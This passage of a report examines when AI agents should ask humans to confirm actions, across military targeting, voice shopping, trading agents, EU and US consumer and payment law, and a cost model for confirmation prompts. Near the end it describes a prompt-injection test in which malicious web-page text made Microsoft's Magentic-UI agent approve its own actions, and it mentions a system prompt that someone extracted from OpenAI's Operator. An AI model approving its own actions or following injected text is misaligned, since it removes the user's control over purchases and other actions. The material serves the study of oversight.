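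These replies establish who has the final say, but not whether that person is in a position to judge. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, raised this objection at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026. She argued that an approval button doesn't demonstrate control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists her as one of five witnesses.

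Mysyshyn's objection can be true even if everything Palantir and Cooper said is true. A human may approve every strike without examining any of the targets, and the approvals alone wouldn't show this, just as Anthropic's 97% approval rate didn't. A military would also need to show things like how often reviewers reject bad targets, what they consult and how long they have.

Critics worry most about time. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification". CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

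But those averages don't show how long anyone spent on a target. If 20 people had divided the first 1,000 targets among themselves and worked around the clock, they could have spent about 29 minutes on each. Planners may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war began. Schwarz's concern is plausible, but testing it would require knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when.

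More time wouldn't have helped with every mistake. On February 28, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare writes that AI's role is unclear. He reports that a preliminary military assessment found that US intelligence maps didn't show that the site, once part of a military base, had long been a school. He also says the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and they blamed human error.

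Whichever account is right, an officer who checked the target against the same outdated map would have approved it. The officer needed different information as well as a chance to refuse. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is sensible as long as the source is also independent and current, since an outdated map is a non-AI source too.

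### Where the US Army plans to use voice

The US Army plans to let crews of future tanks and fighting vehicles operate sensors, communications, drones and other integrated equipment with spoken commands in simple English, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency citing Axios. Mediafax doesn't mention firing weapons. The army is developing the technology for its next tank and for the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle, to speed up crews' tasks and reduce their workload. It could introduce the technology in a coming upgrade after tests with soldiers.

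By this description, the crew members work out the order themselves, as someone does when asking a speaker to set a timer, rather than accepting a recommendation. Medical software uses voice commands in a similarly limited way. Doctors can tell Epic's software to reformat part of a note, or copy the text of a suggested order in Dragon Copilot by voice. A mistake leaves a badly arranged note or the wrong text on the clipboard.

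The closest military parallel to a follow-up command is a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023. CSIS describes an analyst who asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions in ordinary language, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward through the same interface. The demonstration showed capabilities that Palantir was still planning, and CSIS doesn't say that the analyst spoke aloud. But if the assistant can propose an action and carry out "do that", a typed reply could accept the proposal and order the action at once, as the cook's spoken reply does.

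### Why doctors sign and Robinhood's customers may not have to

In medicine and weapons targeting, a person must still act before a recommendation is carried out, whereas Robinhood makes that step optional. The difference probably depends more on who bears the consequences of a mistake than on how serious they are. Seriousness doesn't fully explain it, since an emptied trading account can hurt someone more than an unnecessary blood test.

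| | Act that commits | Who bears a mistake | What anyone can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted medical orders | The clinician's signature | The patient | Cancel the order, if nobody has carried it out yet |
| Robinhood's trading agents | The agent's order, after the customer's approval if the agent asks for it | The customer | Sell the shares at the new price |
| Maven | The user's order to strike | The people at the target, who may be civilians | Call off the strike, if there is still time |

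Letting someone give up a safeguard is easier to justify when it protects only them. A Robinhood customer who skips the approval risks their own deposit, but a doctor who skips the review risks the health of a patient who usually never sees the draft. The people near a military target have even less say.

A signature also identifies who is responsible for the order, which the organisations that employ doctors and officers need to know. Robinhood doesn't need an approval for that purpose because it makes customers accept responsibility for every trade in advance. An approval would still help the customer avoid a bad trade, but the broker's legal position may depend on it less.

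The desire for speed works against human approval in all three fields. Approval is optional in trading, where an agent that trades while its owner sleeps would lose much of its appeal if it had to wait for an answer. Hospitals and the Pentagon have so far mostly tried to speed up the steps around the approval. Oracle's agent shortens the work before a signature, and Maven does the same for the work before an order. A person still approves, but does less of the preparation that might once have made them think about what they were approving.

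The cook's flight is most like the trading case, because the cook pays for the mistake and could reasonably choose to skip the confirmation. But Robinhood's customers set up their agents at a computer beforehand and decide how much money to put at risk. The cook only stored a card, perhaps years ago, and never set a spending limit for the speaker.

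## What does the law require at the moment of commitment?

Some laws require a specific act before a commitment takes effect, such as acknowledging that an order costs money. Others require only that a person be able to exercise "appropriate" judgement, and leave the details to whoever builds or runs the system. Most rules that apply to the kitchen purchase are of the first kind. A cook who said only "Okay, do that" has a good argument for owing nothing in the EU, but a weaker one in the US. Even the EU law was written for buttons and doesn't clearly cover speech.

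### Acknowledging an obligation to pay

The main EU rule is Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive (EUR-Lex, *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2011). It applies when a consumer buys something at a distance "by electronic means". Directly before the order, the seller must make the consumer clearly aware of what they are buying, the total price and the length of any contract. The seller must also ensure that the consumer, when placing the order, explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay.

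If ordering involves "a button or a similar function", the label may contain only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. A seller who fails to get the acknowledgement, or mislabels the button, can't hold the consumer to the order.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this rule strictly in a case known as Fuhrmann-2. In July 2018, a customer reserved four rooms at the Goldener Anker, a German hotel, through Booking.com and didn't turn up. The hotel billed him €2,240, Courthouse News reported. The button he had clicked read "Buchung abschließen", or "complete booking". According to the court's *Contract by electronic means* (2022), only the words on the button count, so a price elsewhere on the page can't make up for a vague label. The court left the German judge to decide whether "booking" necessarily implies payment in everyday German.

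In 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule to payments that depend on a later event. The case concerned Conny, a company that helps tenants recover excess rent and charges them only if it succeeds. The court held that Conny's website still needed a properly labelled button. By the same logic, a user who tells an assistant to buy a flight if the fare drops below €500 should have to acknowledge the obligation to pay when giving that instruction.

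### Whether the rule covers a spoken order

The acknowledgement rule should apply to the kitchen purchase, because an order through an internet-connected speaker is presumably "by electronic means". The sentence about buttons is harder to apply. A spoken command could count as "a similar function" and therefore need a legible label, which a speaker without a screen can't provide. That would rule out buying through such a speaker. Alternatively, the labelling rule may not apply to speech, leaving only the general duty to obtain an explicit acknowledgement.

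"Okay, do that" probably fails on either reading, because it doesn't mention paying. The assistant did state the price, but in Fuhrmann-2 only the wording on the button counted, not the information around it. If a court treated speech the same way, the assistant would need to ask something like "Do you want to order this ticket and pay €640?" and wait for an answer. A court might be more lenient, though, because the meaning of a spoken "yes" depends on the question before it, so it would make little sense to judge the reply alone.

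The directive has other provisions that seem better suited to voice. Under Article 8(4), a seller using a medium with limited space or time must give the main characteristics, the seller's identity, the total price, the right to withdraw and the length of the contract before the purchase. The rest of the required information can follow in another suitable way. For contracts made by telephone, Article 8(6) lets each country require the seller to confirm the offer. In countries that do, the consumer isn't committed until they sign the offer or consent in writing. A smart speaker may not count as a telephone under this rule.

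Neither provision applies to the flight, because Article 3 excludes passenger transport from most of the directive. The acknowledgement rule still applies, as does Article 22, which requires express consent to extra charges. If the assistant booked the right flight but added travel insurance by default, the cook could therefore reclaim the cost of the insurance.

The exclusion also removes the general right to withdraw from a distance purchase within 14 days. Someone who orders a toaster by voice can usually return it without giving a reason, but the cook can't return the ticket. Article 16 makes similar exceptions for hotel rooms, catering and leisure services on a set date, and for goods that spoil quickly. Many of the purchases that assistants now offer to make, such as concert tickets and hot food, are therefore hard to undo in the EU too.

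Article 11 of another EU law, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, requires online sellers to give consumers an effective way to identify and correct input errors before placing an order. The kitchen assistant offered none, so if it took "that" to mean the wrong flight, the cook would find out only after the purchase.

### The EU's proposed rules for buying agents

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, with rules specifically for software that buys things for consumers. The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026), and its text may change there. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the process has no timetable. The rules would apply 12 months after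 the act enters into force, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls that short for a law that would make so many companies redesign their interfaces.

The important provision for voice assistants is Article 26. As the law firm William Fry explains in William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), it covers companies that offer consumers software capable of making contracts without human intervention. When consumers first use such an agent, they must choose one of three settings:

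- confirm every contract that the agent proposes;
- confirm only some contracts, according to criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price;
- confirm nothing, so that the agent buys by itself.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. According to CIOtrends' Czech-language article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the rules also cover an agent whose user approves every purchase, so they would probably cover the kitchen speaker. The agent would have to state the price and the seller's identity before asking for consent.

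Under this law, the cook would at least have chosen a setting, not only stored a card years ago. It is less clear whether "Okay, do that" could count as confirmation under the first setting. The assistant had already given the price, and the cook had agreed to something. If regulators accept a reply to a recommendation as confirmation, the law would guarantee that the cook heard the price, but not that the assistant asked separately whether to buy.

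If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, Article 26 also requires the agent to disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen to confirm nothing. An assistant that earns a commission on the €640 ticket would probably have to say so and ask. CIOtrends reports that the law firm Bristows questions whether a commission paid only after the sale counts as payment for proposing the contract. William Fry points out that a shop's own assistant might never be allowed to buy the shop's products without asking, because the shop has an obvious interest in selling them.

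This rule addresses biased recommendations well, but how often an assistant must ask the user then depends on its provider's business model. An assistant funded by commissions would have to ask before ordering toothpaste, while one funded by subscriptions could buy a €5,000 holiday without asking if the user had chosen the third setting. Frequent questions about small purchases could also cause approval fatigue.

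Breaking these rules would be an unfair commercial practice without further proof of unfairness, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, so it would not apply to share-trading agents like those on Robinhood. A companion directive would amend the Consumer Rights Directive and, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), reduce the information sellers must give before small digital purchases.

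### Tying the payment to an amount

EU payment law comes closest to requiring a real pause before the cook's money moves. Article 97 of the second Payment Services Directive (2015) requires banks and other payment companies to apply *strong customer authentication* when a customer makes an electronic payment. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of the following: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, the authentication must also be tied to the exact amount and payee. Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which sets out the detailed rules, requires that the customer be aware of both and that any change to either invalidate the authentication code.

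The cook's phone would typically show "€640" and the name of the airline, and the cook would approve the payment with a fingerprint. The cook would see the price in writing while still able to refuse, and would have to do something nobody does by accident in conversation. In 2019 the European Banking Authority accepted voice recognition as one possible way to prove identity, so a spoken reply could supply one of the two factors, but not both.

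The exemptions remove this check from many smaller purchases. Banks can skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, within limits on either the number of consecutive payments or their total. They can also skip it for payments of up to €500 that they judge to be low-risk, if their fraud rates are low enough. The €640 ticket is too expensive for either exemption, but payments to sellers on a customer's list of trusted payees can be exempt at any price. Once a customer has authenticated an agreement such as a subscription, later payments that the seller initiates under it mostly don't require strong authentication.

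Strong authentication is meant to stop fraud and is much less effective against bad advice. The screen doesn't need to show that the ticket is non-refundable or that the flight lands after the family dinner. If the payee is a booking company with an unfamiliar name, the message may not even make clear which purchase it is for.

A new Payment Services Regulation is due to replace these rules. The Commission proposed it in 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The Commission's draft kept the link to a specific amount and payee. It also required strong authentication when a customer first authorises a seller to take later payments, and gave customers eight weeks to claim those payments back.

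### Errors and consent in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the EU's payment authentication rule or its labelled button. The nearest thing to a right to undo a mistaken order is section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's *electronic agent*, a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, cancel the transaction if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must notify the other party promptly on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. Sellers can't remove this right through their terms and conditions.

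Suppose the cook meant only to add the flight to the calendar, but said "do that" when the assistant was offering to buy a ticket. That could count as the cook's error, and the assistant gave no opportunity to correct it, so the cook would have a reasonable claim if they contacted the airline as soon as the receipt arrived. If the cook spoke clearly and the assistant misheard, section 10 fits less well because the error wasn't the cook's, and ordinary contract law on mistakes probably applies instead. Section 10 doesn't help with the missed dinner, because the cook ordered that flight on purpose and only later realised it was a bad choice.

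The official commentary on section 10 suggests a confirmation screen as one way to give people an opportunity to correct errors. Sellers therefore have a legal reason to ask "Are you sure?", but the legal test doesn't depend on whether anyone listens to the question. The cook could lose the right to cancel by giving a distracted "yes".

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took a broader approach when it sued Amazon in 2014. Children playing free games on Amazon's devices could spend real money on virtual items, which Amazon charged to the card stored on the account. Amazon didn't require a password when it introduced these purchases in November 2011. In March 2012 it began asking for one, but only for single charges above $20. In 2013 it extended the requirement to more purchases, but once someone had entered the password, a child could often keep buying without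 it for 15 minutes to an hour.

In April 2016, a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Amazon had acted unfairly by charging parents without their express informed consent. No statute required a password, but the judge applied the general ban on practices that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Amazon pointed to its refunds, but the judge found that many parents didn't know about the charges and that the time spent seeking a refund was a further harm. After both sides dropped their appeals in 2017, more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds.

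The ruling should worry any company whose speaker takes orders from anyone in the room, because a child can also say "do that". It helps the cook less, because the cook is an adult who heard the price and answered. The cook would have to argue that replying to advice isn't informed consent to a purchase, which goes further than the judge did.

The cook may have an easier way to cancel. For flights booked at least a week before departure, a US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to hold a reservation for 24 hours without payment or to let the passenger cancel for free within 24 hours, even on "non-refundable" fares. The rule covers only airlines, so a ticket from another seller may not qualify, and the cook would have to notice the problem within a day.

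### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

What the law requires often depends on whom the assistant works for. If the airline runs the assistant, or the assistant sells on the airline's behalf, the airline must obtain the acknowledgement that EU law requires. Without it, the cook doesn't owe the fare. But an assistant that works for the cook might go to the airline's website, fill in the form and click a button labelled "order with obligation to pay". The airline has then met the directive's requirements, even though the cook never saw the label.

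Section 10 of the American model law has the same weakness. It covers errors made in dealing with the electronic agent "of another person", so it doesn't obviously cover mistakes involving an agent that works for the cook. An August 2026 ruling points in a similar direction. A federal appeals court set aside a court order that Amazon had obtained against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. According to William Fry, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the person accessing Amazon's systems under a computer-crime law. The ruling treated the agent's actions as the user's, although the case wasn't about who pays for a bad purchase.

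The Digital Fairness Act wouldn't determine who bears the loss in Europe when an agent misreads an instruction. William Fry notes that the proposal leaves the formation and effect of contracts to national law, so 27 legal systems would decide. A company held liable for an unfair practice could recover money from business partners whose conduct contributed to it, which might include the supplier of the AI model. But the consumer would first need to win a claim against one of these companies.

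The card issuer is unlikely to help when an assistant misunderstands its user and makes an unwanted purchase. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a purchase is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A cook who stored the card and said "do that" gave the assistant at least apparent authority, so the $50 limit, which covers theft, probably doesn't apply.

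### Rules that leave room for judgement

The rules on medical software, trading agents and weapons are mostly less specific than the rules on consumer purchases. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. But the article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action.

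The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate. The act's list of high-risk uses includes some decisions about jobs, credit and public services, but not ordinary shopping. The act doesn't apply to military systems.

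Article 14 isn't in force yet for most systems. High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

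In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software that advises doctors as a medical device. Its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains which software falls outside that regulation. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The guidance covers what the software shows the doctor but doesn't specify how the doctor must approve an order.

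To prescribe a controlled drug such as an opioid electronically, a US doctor must see the patient's name, the drug, the strength and the quantity on the screen, and then sign with two-factor authentication. Medicare's rules for hospitals require a signature on drug orders in general, and allow spoken orders only if they are infrequent.

FINRA's 2026 report warns brokers about AI agents that act without approval or go beyond what the user intended. It suggests that firms consider where a human should be "in the loop", track what their agents do, and restrict what those agents can access. The report creates no new legal duties and doesn't require a customer to approve each trade.

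The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called it a flexible term because the right level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but they review the system rather than each strike. The House bill would add a specific step for individual targets by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated ones with a non-AI source.

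| Rule | Specific act before commitment | What the rule leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | The buyer acknowledges an obligation to pay | How to obtain this by voice |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | The user chooses a setting, then confirms where the setting or a conflict of interest requires it | What counts as a spoken confirmation |
| EU payment rules | The payer authenticates the amount and payee, unless exempt | Which payments are low-risk |
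| US model law, section 10 | None, but a buyer may cancel if there was no opportunity to correct an error | What counts as an opportunity |
| US prescriptions for controlled drugs | The doctor signs with two factors | The medical decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Two people verify a biometric match; none for most systems | Which forms of oversight are proportionate |
| FDA guidance | None | Whether the doctor can review the basis for the advice |
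| FINRA's 2026 report | None | Where to put a human in the loop |
| Directive 3000.09 | None for each strike | Which level of human judgement is appropriate |

A requirement to perform a specific act is much easier to enforce than a duty to allow appropriate judgement. A judge can read the label on a button, and a bank can show that the customer authenticated €640. But people can perform the act without thinking, as most of Anthropic's testers did when they approved a dangerous command, and the law would still treat them as having agreed. A duty to allow appropriate judgement comes closer to what matters, but a breach is hard to prove without records of how people reviewed each case.

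## Which actions should wait for a human decision?

The law gives companies a lot of freedom to decide which actions an assistant should stop for. If the assistant asked for confirmation before everything, from the kitchen lights to the $640 ticket, the cook would probably stop listening. Asking is worthwhile when the action might well be wrong, a mistake would be hard to undo, and the person would have a fair chance of noticing it. By these criteria, the ticket should wait for the cook's decision, but many everyday requests shouldn't have to wait.

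### The case for fewer stops

People often use voice because their hands or eyes are busy. A cook can answer a second spoken question in a few seconds, but confirming on a phone means washing their hands and finding the phone. A screen is a bigger obstacle for someone who is blind or can't hold a phone steady, and who may have to ask someone else to finish every purchase that needs a tap. Someone with a speech impairment may instead prefer one tap to another spoken exchange.

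Constant checking also takes away the benefit of delegating. Twelve people tried *Magentic-UI*, the Microsoft Research agent, on three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and collecting tuna recipes. Five said they would want to use it this way, and one said that watching it throughout "defeats the whole purpose". In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), one of the eight participants in a preliminary study would rather have done a task personally than check every step.

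Removing unnecessary prompts may also help people pay more attention to the necessary ones. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and repetition may be the reason. But they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so asking less often wouldn't be enough by itself.

### A rule for when to ask

Whether to ask depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the user wouldn't want the action;
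- *d*, the chance that asking catches the mistake;
- *L*, the loss that the user can't recover afterwards;
- *c*, the cost of asking, mainly the user's time.

If the assistant acts without asking, the average loss is *pL*. If it asks, the user pays *c* every time and still loses *L* whenever the question fails to catch a mistake. The average cost is then *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

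*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

This is a simplified version of the expected-utility reasoning that Eric Horvitz applied to single decisions by software. Zhou and colleagues cite his reasoning as a forerunner of their own work.

The table uses assumed numbers to illustrate the rule. The assistant gets 3% of purchases wrong. A question takes five seconds of the user's time, which costs about $0.03 at $20 an hour. A mistaken flight costs the full $640, and a mistaken returnable item costs $2 in postage.

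| Purchase | Chance that asking catches a mistake | Average saving from asking | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $640 flight | 50% | $9.60 | $0.03 |
| $640 flight | 5% | $0.96 | $0.03 |
| Returnable item | 50% | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Returnable item | 5% | $0.003 | $0.03 |

Asking about the flight is worth it even if the cook is barely listening. It would still roughly break even if the cook caught only 5% of mistakes and the assistant got only one flight in 1,000 wrong. Asking about the returnable item roughly breaks even with an attentive user, but with an inattentive one the burden of asking is about nine times the benefit.

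Inattention therefore weakens the case for asking about small things. With these numbers, if people catch half the mistakes, asking pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds about $1.85, but if they catch one in twenty, the loss has to exceed about $18.50. Smaller mistakes still cost money, but at that lower rate asking doesn't prevent enough of them to be worthwhile.

For expensive actions, making the question more effective is worth far more than making it shorter. Raising the cook's chance of catching a wrong flight from 5% to 50% would save another $8.64 on average, the value of almost 26 minutes of the cook's time. Even a one-minute confirmation would be worthwhile if it had that effect.

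A single value of *d* doesn't distinguish transmission errors from judgement errors. Suppose 1% of flights are wrong because the assistant misunderstood, and the cook would catch 80% of those on hearing the details. Another 2% are bad recommendations, of which the cook would catch 35%. Together these give the same 3% error rate and 50% catch rate as before. If better speech recognition removed all the misunderstandings, the question would save $4.48 instead of $9.60. It would still be worth asking, but mostly as a check on the assistant's advice.

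Asking for confirmation also affects the seller and the customer differently. When a customer hears the total and decides against the flight, the seller loses a sale, while the customer has spent only five seconds.

### Attention and other people's losses

The rule treats each question separately, but one question can affect how people answer the next. Suppose the assistant asks about 50 returnable items before the cook buys the flight. At a 50% catch rate, those questions together save about 11 cents more than they cost. If they also reduce the chance of catching a wrong flight from 50% to 40%, they cost the cook $1.92 on average. A group of questions can therefore do more harm than good even if each one seems harmless. The size of this effect in a real household is unknown, but it is a reason to leave out questions that barely break even.

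The rule also leaves out losses to other people, unless someone adds them to *L*. If an assistant sends a private message to the wrong person, the sender may be embarrassed, but the friend whose illness it describes loses more. Adding everyone's losses together doesn't fully solve the problem, because it would let a doctor skip a check whenever the time saved was worth more than the average harm to patients, even though the patients don't get that time.

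Averages can mislead about the user's own losses too. Losing $640 may only annoy one person but cause another to miss a rent payment. Anyone who couldn't absorb the loss has reason to want to be asked first, even when the chance of a mistake is tiny.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft sort actions

OpenAI used two of the same considerations in designing Operator, an early agent that used websites on a person's behalf. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the company classified actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator was meant to ask before actions such as buying something, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. On sensitive sites such as email, it paused whenever the user stopped watching. It was meant to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and trading shares, which Robinhood's customers can now hand over to agents.

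Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces part of OpenAI's instructions for its Operator agent, from a copy that Johann Rehberger obtained. They require the agent to ask before the final step of any task "with external side effects", but not before adding items to a cart, so the question comes just before the user is committed.

Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and the user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and got an item wrong in a food order. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes, but these results suggest that a 3% chance of an unwanted purchase is plausible.

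OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it measured this. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If both figures applied to the same tasks, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about. A wrong email address is easier to spot than a dangerous line of code, but 98% is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who stopped the dangerous command. Users could also miss a misdated medication reminder, as Tuohy did when Alexa read her the wrong weekday.

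Later OpenAI models ask for confirmation very reliably before payments. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor asked before 100% of financial transactions in testing and 91% of relevant actions overall, though the company considers the 91% an underestimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 100% for financial transactions, 98% for high-stakes messages and 94% for other actions. Developers can adjust when GPT-5.5 asks, so two products built on it may stop at different points. None of these scores measures whether users catch mistakes when the agent asks.

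In Microsoft's *Magentic-UI*, whether an action needs approval depends more on whether it can be undone than on how much could be lost. Uploading a file always needs approval, scrolling never does, and clicking a button might. Half of the 12 people who tried the system saw no need to approve an item before it went into the cart. Four specifically wanted to approve payments. Two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary, so that no important action would go unapproved.

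Three participants also found it excessive to approve a change to the plan that they had just asked for. The cook might feel the same on hearing "Shall I go ahead?" straight after saying "do that". But those participants already knew what the change was because they had thought of it themselves. The cook has only agreed to the assistant's suggestion, and may not think of it as a purchase until asked a second time.

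### When to check during a longer task

In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil the later steps. If the assistant plans the whole trip to the wedding and picks the wrong day for the flight, the hotel and the rental car will be wrong too. If it asks for confirmation only at the end, the whole plan has to be redone, but confirming every step is tedious.

Zhou and colleagues built a model to calculate when an agent should ask the user to check its work so that the whole task takes the least time. The model assumes that a user who finds something wrong at a checkpoint goes back through the steps since the last checkpoint, finds the first error and explains how to fix it, and that the agent then redoes everything from there. For each possible next checkpoint, the model adds up the time to check, the average time to find and repair errors, and the shortest expected time for the rest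 of the task. It works backwards from the final step and selects the checkpoint with the lowest total.

Errors build up quickly over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 91% of the time, the chance that it completes 12 steps without a mistake is 0.91¹², or about 32%. The experiment used these settings for one of its three tasks, image editing. In the other two, the agent filled a shopping cart and played a cooking game.

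Forty-eight people from a university community did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, and seven preferred the single check.

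This is good evidence that a few well-placed questions can save time and that people don't necessarily resent them. However, the agents were simulated, and nearly every trial contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully. The model also assumes that anyone who checks will recognise a mistake, which sets *d* at 100%. In the preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. Two of those were hotel bookings in which it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong, because it sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. The cook would face the same difficulty in judging a flight.

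The model also accounts only for time, so it could place a checkpoint after the assistant has paid for the ticket. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For the wedding trip, the assistant could check the dates early to save time and still ask the cook before making any nonrefundable payment.

### Undoing the action afterwards

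When an action can be undone, the person can decide after seeing the result, which is often easier than judging a description. Asking before dimming the lights gains nothing, because the cook will see at once if the assistant dims the wrong ones and say so.

Undo fails when the result is permanent or nobody notices the mistake in time. Suppose the cook has 24 hours to cancel the flight and a 50% chance of noticing a mistake by then. The average loss from a wrong flight falls to $320, and asking first would still save $4.80.

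Software may also be bad at undoing its own work. OpenAI tested whether coding agents could reverse their own changes after long tasks while leaving the user's changes intact. GPT-5.5 did this perfectly in 52% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 18%. The tests were deliberately difficult, and cancelling a dinner reservation is much simpler. But a company that offers undo instead of asking for confirmation should first show that the undo works.

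### Acting unless the user objects

With a veto window, the assistant might say, "I'll order the usual groceries at nine tonight unless you tell me not to," and send the list to the cook's phone. The cook can look at it after dinner and needs to respond only if something is wrong. The cook may make a better decision then than if asked in the middle of cooking, because there is time to think and the recommendation is less prominent.

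The weakness is that the assistant treats silence as consent, even if the cook never heard the announcement. A window is reasonable for groceries the household buys every week, because silence probably does mean yes. It is a poor fit for the $640 flight, because someone who hasn't answered may not know about the purchase. A ten-second window on a speaker gives little more protection than no window.

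### Setting limits in advance

A spending limit lets the person decide how much to risk while the assistant chooses what to buy. A limit of $20 per purchase prevents the assistant from buying the flight without asking, even if it badly misunderstands the cook. The cook also needs a limit on the total, because 30 bad purchases at $20 each could cost $600 in a month.

The rule for when to ask can help set the limit. On the assumptions above, a household that usually says yes without listening gains little from being asked about possible losses under about $18.50. It may do better with a low cap on monthly spending and a written list of what the assistant bought. A household that listens carefully could set a lower limit for asking and catch more mistakes.

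### Signing a mandate

A mandate can include more than a price. The cook could authorise a direct flight on Thursday, arriving before the family dinner, for no more than $700. It is hard to prove to the airline and the bank that the cook gave those instructions. Payment systems are built on the assumption that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation for AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol. More than 60 companies, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported the protocol at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

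AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two kinds of signed digital record. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. The protocol has two modes:

- When the user is present, they see the exact order and approve both it and the payment. The merchant signs the order first, and a cryptographic fingerprint ties the mandates to it, so that any later change shows up.
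- When the user is absent, they approve a set of constraints beforehand. The agent finds a purchase, signs the final mandates with its own key and sends them with the user's original authorisation. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the constraints.

In the first mode the user still decides on the particular purchase, while in the second they decide only what would be acceptable and the agent chooses within those bounds. AP2 recommends that advance mandates expire as soon as the task allows. An agent also can't try a second purchase under the same mandate unless the first was rejected, which prevents it from buying three flights with permission for one.

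The user gives consent through a "trusted surface", an interface that must run on ordinary, predictable code and not on a language model. This separation matters because an approval does little to protect the user if the agent can give it. When the developers of *Magentic-UI* switched off its protections, they could use malicious text on a web page to make the agent log in to its own control panel and approve its own actions.

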